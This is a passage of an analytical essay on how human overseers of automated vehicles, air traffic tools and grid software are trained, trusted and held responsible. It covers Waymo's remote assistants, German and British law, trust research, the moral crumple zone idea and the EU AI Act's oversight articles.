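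Where assistants work matters less than how well they know the local roads, how long the data takes to reach them, and whether the regulator can inspect their workplace. A well-trained person in Manila may be safer than a poorly trained one in Phoenix. But an American regulator will find it harder to inspect a workplace in Manila unannounced, or to question someone there after a crash.

### When does advice become driving?

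Waymo says its remote assistants advise its cars but do not control them. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, the company told Markey that it had never driven its cars remotely on US roads and that the software can reject a suggestion. Some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo said they had done so only in training. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 mph, techyes reports.

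Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, disputes Waymo's distinction between remote assistants and drivers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person can become a driver by giving a vehicle just one additional input, even without a steering wheel or accelerator. On this view, a car that requests help may briefly drop from full self-driving to Level 2, with the assistant supervising it, and then return to driving itself.

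California's definitions support Waymo in ordinary cases. Under them, a remote driver performs some of the steering, braking or other driving in real time, while a remote assistant supplies information or a new goal. If an assistant recommends a different street and the software still watches for pedestrians and chooses when to turn, it makes sense to call the recommendation advice.

The definitions depend on what the person does, but the risk depends more on what happens if the person is wrong. Suppose a car stops at a flooded road, and the assistant misjudges the depth and tells it to go through. If the car can measure the water and stop itself from entering, the mistake causes only a short delay. If it can't, the passengers' safety depends on the assistant's answer, which makes that answer a credited human action even though the assistant never touches a control.

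Telling a stopped car to move can also be dangerous, even at very low speed. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A remote assistant who cannot see what is under or beside a car could cause the same kind of injury by telling it to move.

Regulators could use California's system of certifying assistants for each type of request. The company's own training may be enough for requests where the software can detect and reject a bad answer. For other requests, someone independent of the company should test the assistants on realistic camera images, including some where the right answer is to leave the car where it is.

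### Germany and Britain

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving allows vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it continuously. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself into a safe state.

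The supervisor nevertheless needs more formal qualifications than a Californian assistant. Germany's 2022 ordinance required an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field, as well as a driving licence and training from the manufacturer. Technical knowledge may help someone interpret a fault message, but is less obviously useful for judging whether a cyclist is about to move. The requirement also makes supervisors expensive and scarce. A practical test of the decisions they make would be better evidence of competence. Germany has separate rules for remote driving, which it has allowed on a trial basis since December 2025.

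Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility according to whether someone on board must be able to take over. If so, that person is the "user-in-charge", who must be fit and licensed to drive but is not responsible for how the vehicle drives while an approved self-driving feature is on. If the vehicle signals them to take over, they become responsible again once the time allowed for the handover has passed. They remain responsible throughout for matters such as insurance.

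For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operating organisation to oversee the vehicle and deal with problems. It leaves detailed requirements for the organisation's remote staff to later regulations. The company that obtained approval for the self-driving feature is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and one company may hold both roles. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

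The British scheme benefits the person in the car, who no longer has to watch the software continuously or take the blame for its errors. That person must still be able to take over, so regulators must allow enough handover time for a slow driver who has been doing something else. The car also needs a safe way to stop if the driver does not respond.

### The owner who never takes a test

The owner of a Level 2 car gets none of this protection. The software may steer and brake for an hour, but the driver has to watch throughout and correct any mistake immediately. The Uber safety driver had much the same job, but also had three weeks of training, a practice track and a supervisor. A finished product should fail less often than a prototype, but its owner then has fewer chances to learn how it fails.

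Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the law holds these drivers responsible for supervising systems while requiring little training and leaving their role unclear. Their paper is conceptual but draws on interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Some users did not understand the check meant to keep their hands on the wheel, and others deliberately bypassed it. Some used the software in unsafe conditions because they were inexperienced or did not know its limits. The interviews show how these problems arise but can't be used to estimate how many owners have them.

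General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist all required constant supervision, but many of their regular users did not seem to accept that. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, 53% of regular Super Cruise users, 42% of regular Autopilot users and 12% of regular ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The survey measured comfort rather than attention to the road, and different people buy these cars, so it cannot show that one system makes drivers less careful than another.

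Mukherjee and colleagues quote US government guidance that a very good Level 2 system, which the driver must watch constantly, may look the same to the average driver as a Level 3 system, which doesn't require this. Names such as "Full Self-Driving" make the difference harder to see. Britain's 2024 Act creates offences for marketing that misleads people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. This addresses one source of confusion without requiring every owner to take a course.

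Before the self-driving feature first switches on, the driver could have to take a short lesson and test in the parked car. The driver would have to identify situations the feature cannot handle and show how to take over. Every regular driver of the car would need to do this, including family members and people who buy it second-hand. The test should ask what the driver would do in a particular situation, since almost anyone can tick a box agreeing to pay attention.

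The Uber crash suggests that such tests would not be enough, because the safety driver had passed them and still stopped watching the road. After an earlier crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of Level 2 systems to find better ways of detecting whether drivers were engaged. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor that checks for a hand on the wheel. If the driver keeps looking away, the car can sound an alarm, slow down safely and keep the Level 2 system off for the rest of the journey. But a driver can look at the road without taking it in, so the car should still brake for a pedestrian when the driver does not.

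## What makes trust in an operator justified?

The driver of a partly automated car trusts the software to keep the car in its lane, and a pedestrian trusts the driver to step in if the software fails. Either trust can be justified without the other. If the software never fails in ten years, an operator who never checked it has the same clean record as one who checked it constantly, so the record is some evidence about the software but none about the operator.

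### The operator's trust in the software

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. They trace it to three kinds of information, which they call performance, process and purpose. For a tool that warns air traffic controllers about aircraft on conflicting paths, performance is how often its warnings have been right. Process is how it predicts the paths, and whether that method suits the traffic. Purpose is what its designers built it to do, and whether controllers are using it for that.

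According to Lee and See, trust is fragile when it rests on only one of performance, process or purpose. Where failures are rare, operators learn little from performance alone, so they also have to rely on process and purpose. With a machine-learned component, whose process nobody can fully explain, they depend more on purpose.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the software can do, and say it should also be specific, changing from one function to another and from one moment to the next. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had good reason to trust their satellite navigation in general. But in 1995 the antenna cable came loose, and the system began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The crew kept trusting it for more than a day, until the ship ran aground.

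Average reliability is a poor guide. Suppose, for example, that a grid operator uses software that recommends switching operations. Checking a recommendation costs $20 in delay and always exposes any error, while following a wrong one costs $10,000.

| | Settled weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations | 95% | 5% |
| Recommendations that are wrong | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected loss from accepting one unchecked | $5 | $200 |
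| Cost of checking one | $20 | $20 |
| Better choice | Accept | Check |

On average, the software is wrong about once in 680 recommendations. Checking saves money only if the software is wrong more than once in 500, so an operator who knows only the average would accept everything. That costs $14,750 per 1,000 recommendations, compared with $20,000 for checking everything and $5,750 for checking only in storms. Accepting advice unchecked is therefore right on most days but badly wrong on the few stormy ones.

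Software can help by indicating when it is less reliable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed grid assistant that warns operators in advance when its confidence in an action is low. The warning has to be hard to miss. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not notice the small code that their GPS receiver displayed when it switched to dead reckoning. The warning also does not help when the software is confident but wrong.

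### Measuring trust by asking and by watching

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire that asks people to rate statements such as "the system is reliable". They measure reliance from behavior, such as how often people accept advice or open the data behind it.

The two measures can diverge because trust is only one influence on behaviour. Lee and See also list workload, the effort of switching the automation on or off, and people's confidence in their own ability. For example, an operator whose manual skill has faded may rely fully on software they trust only moderately, because they trust themselves even less.

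Scores on two common trust questionnaires, one by Jian and colleagues and one by Chancey and colleagues, are only weakly related, so the questionnaires may not measure the same thing. Lee and See also report a surprising 1993 result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. When the software's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught only 18.7%. Prinzel's undergraduates showed the opposite pattern. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, but they present this as an idea to investigate. An employer who screened out applicants with such a questionnaire could lose the better monitors.

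Behaviour is better evidence, but a simple acceptance rate can mislead too. Suppose two operators each receive 100 recommendations, two of them wrong, and each accepts 98. The first rejects the two wrong ones, while the second rejects two sound ones. An assessor therefore has to count acceptance of good and bad advice separately for each operating condition. Where bad advice is rare, the assessor has to plant some.

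### How air traffic controllers come to trust a colleague

An ethnography, a study of people at their ordinary work, gives a detailed picture of both kinds of trust. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also spoke with 12 controllers and with college instructors.

The controllers' trust in their tools was specific, as Lee and See recommend. One said a tool was right about 90% of the time, but that there were situations where "I've been caught out here before". Another had learned to weed out false alarms, which made up at least half of the conflicts a tool displayed. The controllers learned these limits from experience and from tips shared within their watch, the group that works the same shifts.

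Trainees earn trust by doing the job in front of people who know it well. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. During a five-month basic course, trainees control about 30 simulated exercises. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors, which includes how they recover from mistakes. For the final exercises, instructors write reports giving the evidence for each grade, and a separate assessor weighs the reports together.

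The instructors judge the trainee's method as well as the outcome. Trainees must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, and their instructions must be enough to maintain that separation if they say nothing more. Carvell and colleagues applied the same standard to Hawk, an AI agent that follows hand-written rules. In August 2025 Hawk kept all the aircraft apart in three exercises, so it would have scored perfectly on a count of near-collisions. It passed in controlling, planning and coordination but failed on safety, because the assessor found one unsafe instruction and six occasions when it had not ensured separation.

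Expert judgement of this kind is useful but imperfect. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by trainees and agents, and the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59. Carvell and colleagues describe this agreement as strong, but a single instructor's grade would still be a weak basis for passing anyone.

Trainees then continue with live traffic on a watch, and must qualify for the particular sector of airspace they will control. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers were more cautious and formal with newly qualified colleagues, and made their intentions more explicit. With colleagues they knew well, they used unspoken agreements and shortcuts that moved aircraft through faster and saved fuel. The qualification gave controllers a reason for basic trust in a new colleague, and they learned how much more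 to trust that person by working together.

The ethnography does not show that this trust was accurate, because the researchers did not compare controllers' opinions of one another with an independent measure of skill. A watch could also come to trust someone who is merely confident or familiar.

### What survives when software does most of the work

Carvell and colleagues knew of no operational system that made controllers' decisions for them, so nobody has yet been able to study a watch that mostly supervises automation. But some of the practices above depend on people doing visible work, and those practices would be at risk on such a watch.

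Instructors could still grade trainees in a simulator, but they would have to see the trainees' reasoning. They could ask trainees to state a plan before the software shows its own, then to explain any difference. Otherwise, instructors could not tell a trainee who understands the traffic from one who simply agrees with the software.

Everyday observation on the watch would suffer more. Colleagues would mostly see the software's style of controlling, and if software also arranged the handovers between sectors, they would lose the dealings through which they now get to know one another. Shared tips about the tools would become more valuable but scarcer, because each watch would see few failures. The operating organisation could compensate by circulating recordings of failures from other sites.

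British controllers must also complete at least 14 hours of controlling a month to stay qualified. That rule may no longer protect their skill if hours spent supervising software count. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating people between roles and keeping some hands-on controlling, which would preserve both their skill and opportunities to observe them.

The design of the software also matters. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool used in a grid control room, which presents evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. This is meant to keep operators from relying on the tool too much or too little. The operator still has to make a choice and give reasons for it, which colleagues can judge.

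### When is it fair to hold a supervisor responsible?

People who trust an operator usually expect to hold that person responsible if something goes wrong. Holding the operator responsible is fair only if the job gave them a real chance to prevent the harm, which depends on five conditions.

The operator needs information about what the software is doing and how it can fail, which the Lion Air pilots lacked. The operator also needs enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act, even when another vehicle or alarm needs immediate attention. Finally, the operator must have current skills. An employer that removes all opportunities to practise shares responsibility for a clumsy takeover, even if the operator is licensed.

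Authority means being able to stop the system without asking permission. If a supervisor has to call a manager first, the manager has the authority and should be responsible for the delay.

Finally, operators need protection when a stop proves unnecessary, because even when stopping is justified, most stops may prove unnecessary. Suppose a warning sign indicates a real fault one time in 20, a stop costs $10,000, and ignoring a real fault costs $1 million. Continuing costs $50,000 on average, so the operator should stop every time, even though 19 of every 20 stops will prove unnecessary. If the employer reprimands operators for those stops, they will receive 19 reprimands for each accident they prevent and will soon learn to delay stopping.

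The conditions concern what the job made possible, so they do not excuse an operator who could have done it properly and did not. Uber's safety driver in Tempe was responsible for not watching the road, while Uber was responsible for relying on one unsupervised person and for software that did not alert her in time.

### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors divided the blame differently. They decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

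In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control, protecting the technology and its makers. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447. The operator is easy to blame because they were the last to touch the controls, while the decisions that led to the failure may have been made over many years and in many departments.

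Elish's argument rests on a few well-known cases, so it shows how blame can shift to the operator but not how often it does. Blame does not always shift this way. A court convicted Airbus and Air France over the crash of Flight 447, though only 17 years later.

The main reply is that clear human responsibility keeps people attentive. If supervisors know that the company will answer for every failure, they may stop checking. Some evidence supports this. In an experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors of automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as responding quickly, did not have that effect. In an earlier study of professional pilots by the same group, however, telling pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no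 clear difference, although those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

These results support holding operators responsible for checking, which they can control, but not for failures that checking could not have caught. The threat of punishment cannot give operators more time or a better display, and it may lead them to hide mistakes that the organisation needs to know about. An employer can therefore discipline an overseer who never opened the relevant data, but the employer remains responsible for whether opening it would have been enough to catch the failure.

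### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management. The duties for AI in products covered by Annex I start on 2 August 2028.

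Article 14 concerns design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must make a high-risk system that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
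- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the "deployer", here the operating organisation, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The 2026 amendments left the wording of both articles unchanged.

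Article 4 covers staff knowledge of AI more generally. It has applied since February 2025 to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and under the amended article they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. EU lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as a reason for the change. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the Act listed no fine for breaching Article 4. The amendments did not add one, though member states must still set penalties for infringements of the Act.

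Many operators who supervise vehicles and machines fall outside Articles 14 and 26. For cars, trains, marine equipment and, since the amendments, machinery, the Act leaves AI safety components to the laws for those products. When the Commission writes rules for such components in aviation, it must take account of the Act's design requirements, including Article 14. It need not take account of Article 26, so aviation's own licensing rules still govern the competence of the people involved.

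Older systems may also be exempt. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the duties generally apply only once the system's design changes significantly. A grid company could therefore run a system installed in 2027 for years without having to meet either article. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older systems into line.

### What would show that oversight works

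According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether they can do it. The table compares the five conditions for responsibility with the Act and suggests better evidence than a chart.

| Condition | Where the Act covers it | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
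| Information | Article 14, on understanding, monitoring and interpreting the system | Overseers use the real display to explain what the software is doing in an unfamiliar case |
| Time | Only by implication, since oversight must be effective | Response times of unwarned staff with a normal workload, including the slowest, compared with the deadline |
| Skill | Article 26, on competence and training | Results on planted errors of several kinds, with false alarms counted |
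| Authority | Article 14, on overriding and stopping; Article 26, on authority | Records of ordinary staff stopping the system without a manager's approval |
| Protection | At most, the word "support" in Article 26 | What happened afterwards to people whose stops proved unnecessary |

The gaps on time and protection matter because an organisation could satisfy the wording of both articles and still put its overseer in a moral crumple zone. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how far the overseer followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. An investigator should also ask whether anyone could have followed those instructions in the time available.

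A training record is weak evidence even of skill, because it shows only that someone attended a course and perhaps passed a test that day. Bahner's students would all have had good training records, yet most of them followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Making people aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, is therefore only a start.

An organisation can do less to satisfy Article 4 of the AI Act. In guidance on the article's original, stricter wording, the European Commission warned that asking staff to read the instructions might not be enough. But the law firm Burges Salmon reported that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew. *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, from the law firm CMS, advised keeping records of training and said that formal certification was not required. Such records may well satisfy Article 4, but they should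 not be enough for Article 26, which requires the people assigned to oversight to have the necessary competence.

Override logs are more informative if an assessor knows roughly how often the software is wrong. Suppose it errs once in 1,000 decisions and an overseer reviews 5,000 in six months. Those decisions should include about five errors, and the chance that they include none is under 1%, so a log with no overrides almost certainly means that the overseer let at least one error through. If the overseer reviews only 500 decisions, there is a 61% chance that none was wrong, so an assessor can conclude very little from an empty log.

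Planted errors can fill that gap, but at one a month, the six months of logs the Act requires would contain too few results to show much. An organisation that wants to demonstrate competence should keep the results for several years, along with the software version in use and the conditions at the time. A regulator could then see whether the overseer catches errors in the storm as well as settled weather.
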